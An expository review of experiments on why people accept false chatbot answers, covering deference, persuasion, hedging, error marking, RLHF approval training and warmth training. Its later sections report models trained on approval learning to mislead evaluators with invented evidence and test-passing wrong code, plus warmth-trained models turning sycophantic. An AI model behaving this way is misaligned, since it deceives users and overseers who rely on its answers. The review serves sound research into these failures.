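Because the experiments randomized when the chatbot was wrong, they show that its wrong answers caused mistakes people would not have made alone. They don't show that people were foolish to follow it. The bonus and feedback experiment also shows that people could tell right answers from wrong ones better than they usually did. Someone who trusts a source and doesn't check it will accept its true and false answers at similar rates, however able they are to tell them apart. The small gap between 92.7% and 79.8% may therefore reflect a lack of checking more than a lack of knowledge.

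People may accept an even larger share of false answers in ordinary use, because someone who has seen fifty correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### Questions people would rather not answer

Participants in the puzzle experiments had to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline, so they could measure suspension of judgement. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in *Momo*. People rarely write such details down, so a model trained mostly on text has little chance to learn them. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always answered these questions wrong.

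In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so a replication used wrong answers the researchers had saved in advance. In the replication, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with access to it.

The next three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of one of these experiments, which had 843 participants and showed a reminder of the payments with every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

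| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The AI led people to answer questions they would have left blank, but it also cut the share of right answers, so some people must have given up a right answer that they knew or would have guessed. Under the payment rule, a person who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. People without AI lost about 3 cents on average, and people with AI lost about 36 cents.

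Putting money at stake still led people in this experiment to consult the AI less (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), decline more often and get more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but it did not measurably do so in any of the three experiments. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages. Without money at stake, people declined 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer and 35% when they didn't, so AI reduced declining even when people hadn't chosen to consult it.

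Another of the experiments measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when it was. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. People with AI reported well over 50 on average, so answering nearly everything was consistent with what they believed. What they believed was wrong. People without AI may have answered too readily, since they averaged 37.7 but declined only 21% of the questions. (This treats the ratings as probabilities, and some people may have meant something looser.)

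Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design deals with the objection about sensible deference. They say nobody can sensibly delegate to an AI that is nearly always wrong, so the fall in "I don't know" answers must reflect a tendency to defer. This doesn't follow, because whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person can know about the adviser, and these participants could not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. A person who expects an AI to know about films should become more confident and say "I don't know" less often after reading its answer.

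The objection doesn't undermine their finding that an available answer nearly eliminates "I don't know" responses, but that finding isn't evidence of irrationality. The effect of money is better evidence that people could have been more careful, since the same wrong advice led to fewer mistakes when mistakes cost money. Nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as often when the AI is usually right. If they do, correct answers would replace most of those responses. Several newer models got most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them, though all failed the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

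### What people learn from an adviser's record

The case for deference assumes that people have some basis for thinking the adviser reliable, and that they would notice if it weren't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments, most of which went as follows:

1. Participants answer 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rate their confidence in each answer.
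2. They discuss four of the questions with a chatbot, which the researchers have told to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
3. They discuss a fifth question, on which the chatbot always argues against the participant's own answer.
4. After each conversation they answer the question again. Some participants then see the correct answer, and the rest get no feedback.

The main measure is how often the chatbot persuades people to switch answers in the fifth conversation. Some people would switch anyway because they had only been guessing, so Jones and colleagues compare this rate with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence from 0 to 1. Someone who is completely unsure (*c* = 0) would switch half the time by chance, and someone who is certain (*c* = 1) never would.

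In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence about the fifth question. The third experiment used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a false answer. The figures below are for conversations with the chatbot.

| | Chatbot always right before | Half right | Never right | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
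| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 39% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% | about 3% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% | about 3% |

With feedback, people followed a chatbot with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no clear difference. People followed the chatbot that had always been wrong more (48%) than the one that had always been right (38%), but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The third experiment is the best test of feedback's effect because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two took place at different times.

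Feedback didn't protect people from every false answer, though. When the chatbot gave a false answer after a perfect record, 67% of people with feedback abandoned a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. Those with feedback had learned that the chatbot was reliable, so they trusted it the one time it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, the chatbot was right or wrong at random. People couldn't use its record to decide which answers to reject, so they must have improved by examining the answers. Feedback can therefore teach people how far to trust a source or prompt them to check what it says, but they need to check to catch a reliable source's rare mistakes.

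People without feedback noticed some difference in accuracy. In the second experiment's first four conversations, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. At the end, they also estimated that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors. But they followed it on the fifth question as readily as anyone else. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it 61% of the time. Following it was partly reasonable, since they had little confidence in their own answers to that question.

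This weakens the case for deference but doesn't refute it. People who get no feedback have only weak evidence that an adviser is bad, so it isn't obviously irrational for them to keep following it. But their trust depends on what they assumed at the start, and it would stay about as high if the adviser were bad. Jones and colleagues found that trust in chatbots began high and fell when people saw mistakes, but found only limited evidence that a good record increased it. People who ask a chatbot about history or their diet may wait a long time for a correction, or never get one.

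The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and nobody paid them for being right. They had only five short conversations with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year has more chances to notice when it is wrong, but usually isn't shown the correct answer.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the person being advised, the figures were 83% and 50%.

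A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded people 51% and 45% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The human advisers were ordinary members of the public who often didn't know the subject, so these results don't show that people prefer machines to human experts. When the human advisers had a true answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One argued that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person, and those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance. They were about as easy to persuade whether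 they guessed human or AI, which suggests that what the adviser wrote mattered more than who they thought had written it.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

False claims might be harder to defend than true ones because the arguments for them lead to contradictions that a listener can spot. If so, conversation would protect people from believing false claims even when they can't look anything up.

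Jones and colleagues found limited support for this. In their first experiment, the chatbot won people over slightly more often when arguing for a false answer (82%) than for a true one (76%), but the difference could be due to chance. In the pooled first and last conversations from all four experiments, chatbots won people over 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one.

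The advantage depended on how confident people were at the start. It was about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 at 90%. Nearly all of it came from people who were initially right, who were harder to persuade the more confident they were. This is limited reassurance, because people usually ask chatbots about things they aren't sure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people were right on these deliberately tricky questions, where 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

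The advantage also depended on the chatbots arguing for their answers. Some participants in the third experiment got only a message saying which answer was correct, with no reasons. Without feedback, these messages moved people about as often when they were false (32%) as when they were true (25%). Part of the advantage in conversation came from the chatbots conceding, which they did in 8.0% of the conversations where they had a false answer to defend, but only once in 1,467 with a true one. Without the conversations that included concessions, the pooled advantage narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), but leaving them out also removes people who may have won the argument because they understood the question.

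Other experiments have found a larger advantage for true answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had judges answer hard questions about a text that they couldn't read in full. In one version, a single human expert who had read the text argued for one of two answers. The expert's answer was correct half the time, and the judges chose correctly 74% of the time. They sided with the expert 48 percentage points more often when the expert was right, while the difference for the chatbots was ten points. When two experts argued for opposite answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. The judges could see verified quotations from the text, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the speaker's honesty. Participants in the chatbot experiments had only the chatbot's word and what they already knew.

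The truth's advantage may also shrink as the persuader gets better. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which more skilled debaters weakened this advantage when only one side argued. The fourth experiment would fit this pattern, since the advantage was 32 points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference between these advantages was not statistically significant.

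In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, about 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without its safety training raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version did much the same. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less able to promote the theories.

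That last result suggests that the truth has an advantage because a false claim is harder to make convincing when the persuader has to stick to the facts or the listener can see the source. A persuader who can invent evidence can make a false claim sound as well supported as a true one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots made false statements in 94% of conversations when arguing for a false answer and in 7% when arguing for a true one, and the listeners mostly had no way to check.

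### True answers that people don't take up

People can also fail to benefit from a correct answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot still got 29% of the puzzles wrong when it was set to give the right answer. About 4 points of that came from people who saw the right answer and rejected it, and the other 25 came from people who never asked the chatbot. A false acceptance rate doesn't include either kind of error.

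A medical trial led by Oxford researchers shows how large the loss can be. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a medical problem and asked them which conditions might explain it and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

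The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on their own, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Participants often left out details that the model needed, so some of them never got a right answer to accept or reject. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, and many participants didn't include it in their final answer. The models usually suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and participants had to choose among them without medical training. Someone who chose a wrong condition when the reply also included a right one accepted a false answer and passed over a true one.

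## Experiments that vary how the answer is worded

Language models write false answers in the same fluent, orderly prose as true ones, so a reader who judges by the prose will accept both. To measure how much presentation affects acceptance, researchers keep an answer's facts the same and change how they are presented.

Some of these changes are meant to make readers more careful. They can improve discrimination, or they can only raise the acceptance threshold, in which case readers accept fewer answers, both true and false. The table adds two hypothetical warnings to the earlier example of user A, one on every answer and one only on answers in which the model has low confidence.

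| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Warning on doubtful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 | 70 |
| False answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 76 | 68 | 82 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.40 |

Both warnings would look successful in an experiment that used only false answers. But the general warning makes user A reject 12 more true answers and accept only four fewer false ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a false answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a true one. A general warning could also make people read more carefully and get better at telling true answers from false ones, but only an experiment that includes true answers can show this.

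### Conversational and polite answers

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a false answer. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant wrote in a very conversational style in half of the conditions, and people trusted it more in those conditions.

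The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and others had a button that checked whether evidence backed the answer. Clicking the button was optional for some of them and required for others before they could continue. In a university news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the warning icon alone did not reduce it.

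People who chose to click the optional button may already have doubted the answer, which would make the button look more effective than it was. A more basic limitation is that every answer was false. The conversational style may raise trust in true answers just as much, and the button may make people doubt true answers too. A check that confirms true answers and contradicts false ones should help people tell them apart, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

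In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. A control group worked alone, while the other students saw a simulated chatbot's answers, of which 21 were right and nine were wrong. Each wrong answer matched one of the question's four options. The chatbot's tone was neutral for some students and polite for others, with phrases such as "with respect". Students with the polite chatbot were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and had a higher threshold for accepting an answer.

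Pak and colleagues made the polite answers by asking a model to add politeness markers and make the text less conversational, like an encyclopedia entry. Politeness in their experiment was therefore close to the opposite of a chatty style, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the health experiment, even though a polite chatbot sounds like a friendly one.

The rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The false answer names an invented immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni, and its polite version ends with the remark that his role warrants "polite further inquiry". The polite version of the true answer, which names the architect Julia Morgan, contains no hint of doubt. If other false answers contained similar hints, the students may have been responding to those rather than to the politeness.

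### Answers that admit doubt

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" helps a reader tell true answers from false ones only if it appears more often on the false ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers, but the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were too uninformative to help much.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced overreliance and made people's final judgments more accurate. That is a better result than a fall in trust alone, but it doesn't prove that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is wrong more than half the time, people also become more accurate just by accepting fewer answers.

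Readers may dislike hedges even if hedges help them. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, ran four experiments with 300 people in the United States. In one, 71 people compared pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to have information on. One answer in each pair said that the model might lack the information, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this difference, so people could tell which answer was false. They preferred the false one in 69.6% of 355 choices.

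Another 80 people made the same choice and then had to say whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before correcting it. This hardly changed preferences, and people still chose the false answer 68.25% of the time. Of those who chose it, 85% judged the sentence correctly, against 92% of those who chose the admission, a difference that could be due to chance. So most people who preferred a false answer do not seem to have accepted it as true.

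The reason is unclear. On a 5-point scale, participants in the second of these experiments rated how important it was for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information at 4.8, and to provide information even if incorrect at 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the participants to people who say they prefer healthy food but choose junk food. A simpler possibility is that participants took the question to be about which answer looked better, since the instructions asked only which they preferred and they didn't need to use the information. Someone who needed to know the result of a real election might choose differently.

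Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to play the participants, giving it their age, gender and education. In the first of the two experiments, ChatGPT chose the admission 70.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the real participants. A researcher who used a model in place of human raters would have reached the opposite conclusion about what people prefer.

### Marking errors or hiding them

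A developer who can estimate which parts of an answer are false can mark or remove them. The other two experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tested whether people want the marks. In the marked version of each answer, true facts were bold and underlined, while false ones were grey and crossed out. In the first of these experiments, 74 people chose the unmarked version 60% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 61%). In the second, 75 people had to judge a sentence after each choice, and they chose the unmarked version 51% of the time.

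Having to judge the truth therefore seems to make people more willing to have errors marked, although it did not make them choose an admission of ignorance over a falsehood. The marks helped somewhat with the judging task, and participants said the marks made fact-checking more convenient but looked less neat. The evidence that judging changed people's preference is weak, because Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues treated all 370 choices in the first experiment as independent even though each person made five. If each person's five choices reflected a single opinion, the 60% preference for unmarked answers would have a margin of error of about ±11 points, so there may have been no such preference to change. The 69.6% preference for confident falsehoods would still hold after the same correction.

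The marks also did less for accuracy than one would expect. The chosen version stayed on the screen, so people who picked the marked one could tell from its formatting whether the sentence was true. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for people who picked the unmarked version, and this difference could also be chance.

Do and Geyer tested marking and hiding. They asked 148 employees of their own company, IBM, to imagine they were journalists. Each person read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the claims in each biography were false, according to human annotators' labels from an earlier dataset. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia page to check.

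Each participant saw one of five versions. Suppose the biography says that a man studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950, and the move to Paris is false. One version left the sentence unchanged, one highlighted the false part in orange, and one highlighted the true part in blue. The fourth replaced the false part with "[..]", and the fifth made it vague ("before moving to another country in the 1950s").

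| What people saw | Right verdicts | Opened Wikipedia | Trust (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answer | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People gave significantly more correct verdicts when the false parts of an answer were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Neither way of hiding the errors did significantly better than the original answer on this measure, but both raised trust. People also accepted fewer false statements with the vague version than with the highlighted one, while the share of true statements they rejected didn't measurably change, so the vague version did not just make them accept less of everything.

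The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights followed the same labels that Do and Geyer used to score the verdicts. Someone who rejected whatever was highlighted in orange and accepted the rest would have got nearly everything right. People got only 66% right, so many must have ignored or misunderstood the highlights. Do and Geyer mention an earlier experiment in which participants were confused about why an AI was highlighting its own mistakes and felt that it shouldn't show the mistakes at all.

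The experiment is weak evidence that hiding errors improved people's ability to spot them. The false statements people had to judge came from the original biography and no longer appeared in the two versions that hid errors. A participant could reject "he moved to Paris in 1950" just because the answer didn't mention Paris. In ordinary use, readers would benefit because they would never see the deleted claim. Hiding errors makes the answer more truthful, which lowers false trust even if readers are no better at judging what remains.

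That benefit depends on finding the errors. Do and Geyer used human labels and corrected the vague rewrites by hand, but a real product would need an automatic detector. Suppose a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them false, and a detector removes 12 of the false ones but also two true ones. The remaining text has 20 facts, three of them false, so the error rate falls from 44% to 15%. But readers who know that the system removes doubtful claims may be more likely to believe the three errors it missed. Do and Geyer's experiment couldn't test this because it left no known errors in the hidden versions.

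### Why wording persuades

Psychological research from long before chatbots suggests several explanations for why people believe false statements. The chatbot experiments test some of these much better than others.

People may treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read. A chatbot's smooth sentences may have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written false answers.

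This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because Oliveira and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the same answer. The evaluators may have missed more errors because the tasks were harder. Do and Geyer's results are slight evidence against ease of processing, since people trusted the biographies with gaps exactly as much as the vague ones, which had no gaps. A proper test needs smooth and clumsy versions of both true and false answers.

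Familiarity can also make people believe a statement. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Students came to rate the repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether or not they were actually true. Fazio and colleagues later found, in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), that repetition can have this effect even on people who know the right answer.

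None of the experiments on wording varies repetition, so they don't measure its effect on chatbot users. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a conversation persuaded people more often than a bare hint. This could be because a conversation usually repeats its main claim, but it could equally be because a conversation also gives reasons. Repetition might have a larger effect in daily use, where someone can see the same myth in answers from several chatbots over a few months.

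The idea that people read confidence as competence has better support. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, had people compare two fictional financial advisers, and they tended to prefer the more confident one even though he was overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues varied only how sure a language model's explanation sounded, and readers gave higher ratings when it sounded more sure. The preference for confident falsehoods in *Fool Me, Fool Me* doesn't add support, because those participants already knew which answer was false. They may like a confident tone without taking it as evidence.

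In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues had people judge two witnesses in a mock trial. People found the more confident witness more credible at first, but found the less confident one more credible after learning that both had made a mistake. Chatbot users often don't learn that an answer was wrong, so a confident chatbot may keep its advantage for a long time.

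Beliefs about machines might also matter. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, found that people who thought of machines as more secure and trustworthy than humans were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine. Liao and Sundar studied the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. They concluded that a conversational style raises trust by making people less likely to see the assistant this way.

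Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random, so their experiment is good evidence that style affects trust. It is weaker evidence about the belief, which they measured but didn't assign. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they instead attributed the effect to a feeling of social presence, as if someone were there. Both could play a part, but the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for either explanation. Jones and colleagues found that people were about as easy to persuade whether they guessed that their adviser was human or AI, which also suggests that beliefs about machines aren't the main cause of false acceptance.

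The last explanation is that checking a statement takes effort. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. When people had to do another task while reading, the false statements had more influence on the prison sentences they recommended. This suggests that people tend to believe a statement as they read it, and that rejecting it takes additional effort.

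Even a reader with the energy to check an answer may have good reason not to. Suppose that checking takes three minutes and always reveals any error, and that acting on a false answer would waste 30 minutes. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong expects checking to save six minutes, which is more than it takes, but a reader who puts the chance at 5% expects it to save only a minute and a half. A confident or friendly tone that lowers a reader's estimate from 20% to 5% can therefore stop the reader from checking, as well as make the answer more believable.

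The experiments give little direct support for this effect of tone. The review table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates experiments that focus on skepticism, verification or reliance, a useful distinction because a person can doubt an answer without checking it. Do and Geyer measured checking, and none of their five versions measurably changed how often people opened the Wikipedia page. They note that Kim and colleagues also found no clear effect of expressed uncertainty on people's use of sources. The buttons in the health experiment come closer to testing whether effort affects checking, because they reduced it to one click. Still, only about half of the people with a choice used them.

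Making checks easier also helps only if the checks work. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) followed people who used web search and chat to answer questions, some about medical evidence. People who checked more extensively were no more likely to reach the right answer, particularly on the harder tasks. They may have checked more because they were already struggling, so this doesn't prove that checking is useless. One participant succeeded by asking the chatbot for studies that supported its claim. People who use this tactic still need to read the studies, because the real papers cited in HalluHard often failed to support the claim.

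## Experiments that train or prompt models to win approval

The experiments on wording changed an answer's presentation but kept its facts the same. Training a model to please people can change both. In several experiments, researchers trained or prompted models to win people's approval, then checked whether the models' answers became more or less true.

### How RLHF works

RLHF has three steps:

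1. People judge a model's answers. Usually they see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point for A means 73%.
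3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often subtract a small penalty when the model drifts far from where it started.

Nobody checks the new answers in the third step, so the model can improve its score with anything that earns a high one, true or not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish three scores:

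- *Correctness* is whether the answer matches the key.
- *Human judgement* is whether a person with limited time considers the answer correct.
- The *training reward* is a cheap automatic stand-in for human judgement, such as a reward model's score.

The first is truthfulness and the second is acceptance. RLHF directly raises only the third, and developers hope that the other two will follow.

### Approval without correctness

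Wen and colleagues tested this hope with two models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Llama 2 answered reading questions from QuALITY. For each question, it read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

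The evaluators were 10 engineering and computer science students and 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model, trained on public votes between chatbot answers, and a specific one, trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitates evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, better than correctness did (0.49) and nearly as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

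Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three cases.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

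After training with the specific reward model, evaluators would have done better by tossing a coin.

Nearly all of the extra approvals appear to have gone to wrong answers, so the evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become readier to say "correct", they should have approved more right answers too. If correctness stays the same, the rise in approval minus the rise in wrong verdicts is twice the change in the number of right answers approved. As a share of all answers, the number of right answers approved changed by about +1 percentage point with the general reward model, −5 with the specific one and 0 for programs.

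The model's errors were harder to find after training, though the evaluators spent at least as long checking its answers. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One program passed four evaluator-written tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

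### Correctness without approval

Wen and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rewarding a model only when its answer was right or its program passed every test. People evaluated its answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the other rewards. On the reading questions, the reward did not encourage good arguments, so the model's arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "not sure".

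In one experiment, training raised approval without raising correctness. Alone, that result could be explained by faulty training code or by tasks too hard for these models. The reverse experiment makes both explanations less likely, because the same method raised correctness when correctness was rewarded. Only the reward differed between the experiments, so it determined whether truth or acceptance improved. This is direct evidence that training can improve either one without the other.

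The study is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots because its models were small and old, and its evaluators had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors.

The confidence ratings from the experiment deserve little weight. Evaluators of programs earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they earned $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for a wrong one, and "unsure" always paid $2. Someone who thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct can expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from saying 75% and $2 from saying "unsure". Even someone who is only guessing earns the most on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule (one under which people earn most by reporting what they believe)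 and caution against reading the ratings as probabilities.

### A replication that failed

The most serious criticism is that the models were not given enough of the passage in the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The model in training received only its first few hundred tokens, which weren't enough to determine the answer to 86–88% of the questions.

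A model in this position can still learn to make its answers sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, the reward rose but accuracy didn't. The trained model also gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. So the loss of truthfulness in this task seems to have come from a reward that couldn't detect truth, and access to the passage removed most of the problem.

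Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with another version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that withholding the passage reflects the situation of real people, who don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, since many people rate chatbot answers without looking anything up. But their paper presented the experiment as standard RLHF and didn't mention either restriction. It is also hard to see why a company would train a model to answer questions about text the model can't read.

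Part of the finding survives the critique. The evaluators had the passage and still approved many more wrong answers after training, so training can raise acceptance without raising truth, even if ordinary RLHF does so less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the experiment with the specific reward model. Nobody knows whether people would also find the remaining wrong answers (28%) more convincing after the corrected training. The programming result is less vulnerable to the critique, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

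Training a model to win approval can also make its answers worse in ways that an answer key doesn't measure. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A model could do more of all four without saying anything false, so it could keep its score on a test of short factual questions.

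### Training a model to sound warm

Training can make a model less accurate even when it doesn't reward approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. They instructed it to keep the exact meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

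*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the researchers checked that the models had become warmer. They used a score based on how much more likely a text is after words like "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on resisting conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so some of these increases are large in relative terms.

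Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. A user might say they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat, then ask whether it is.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

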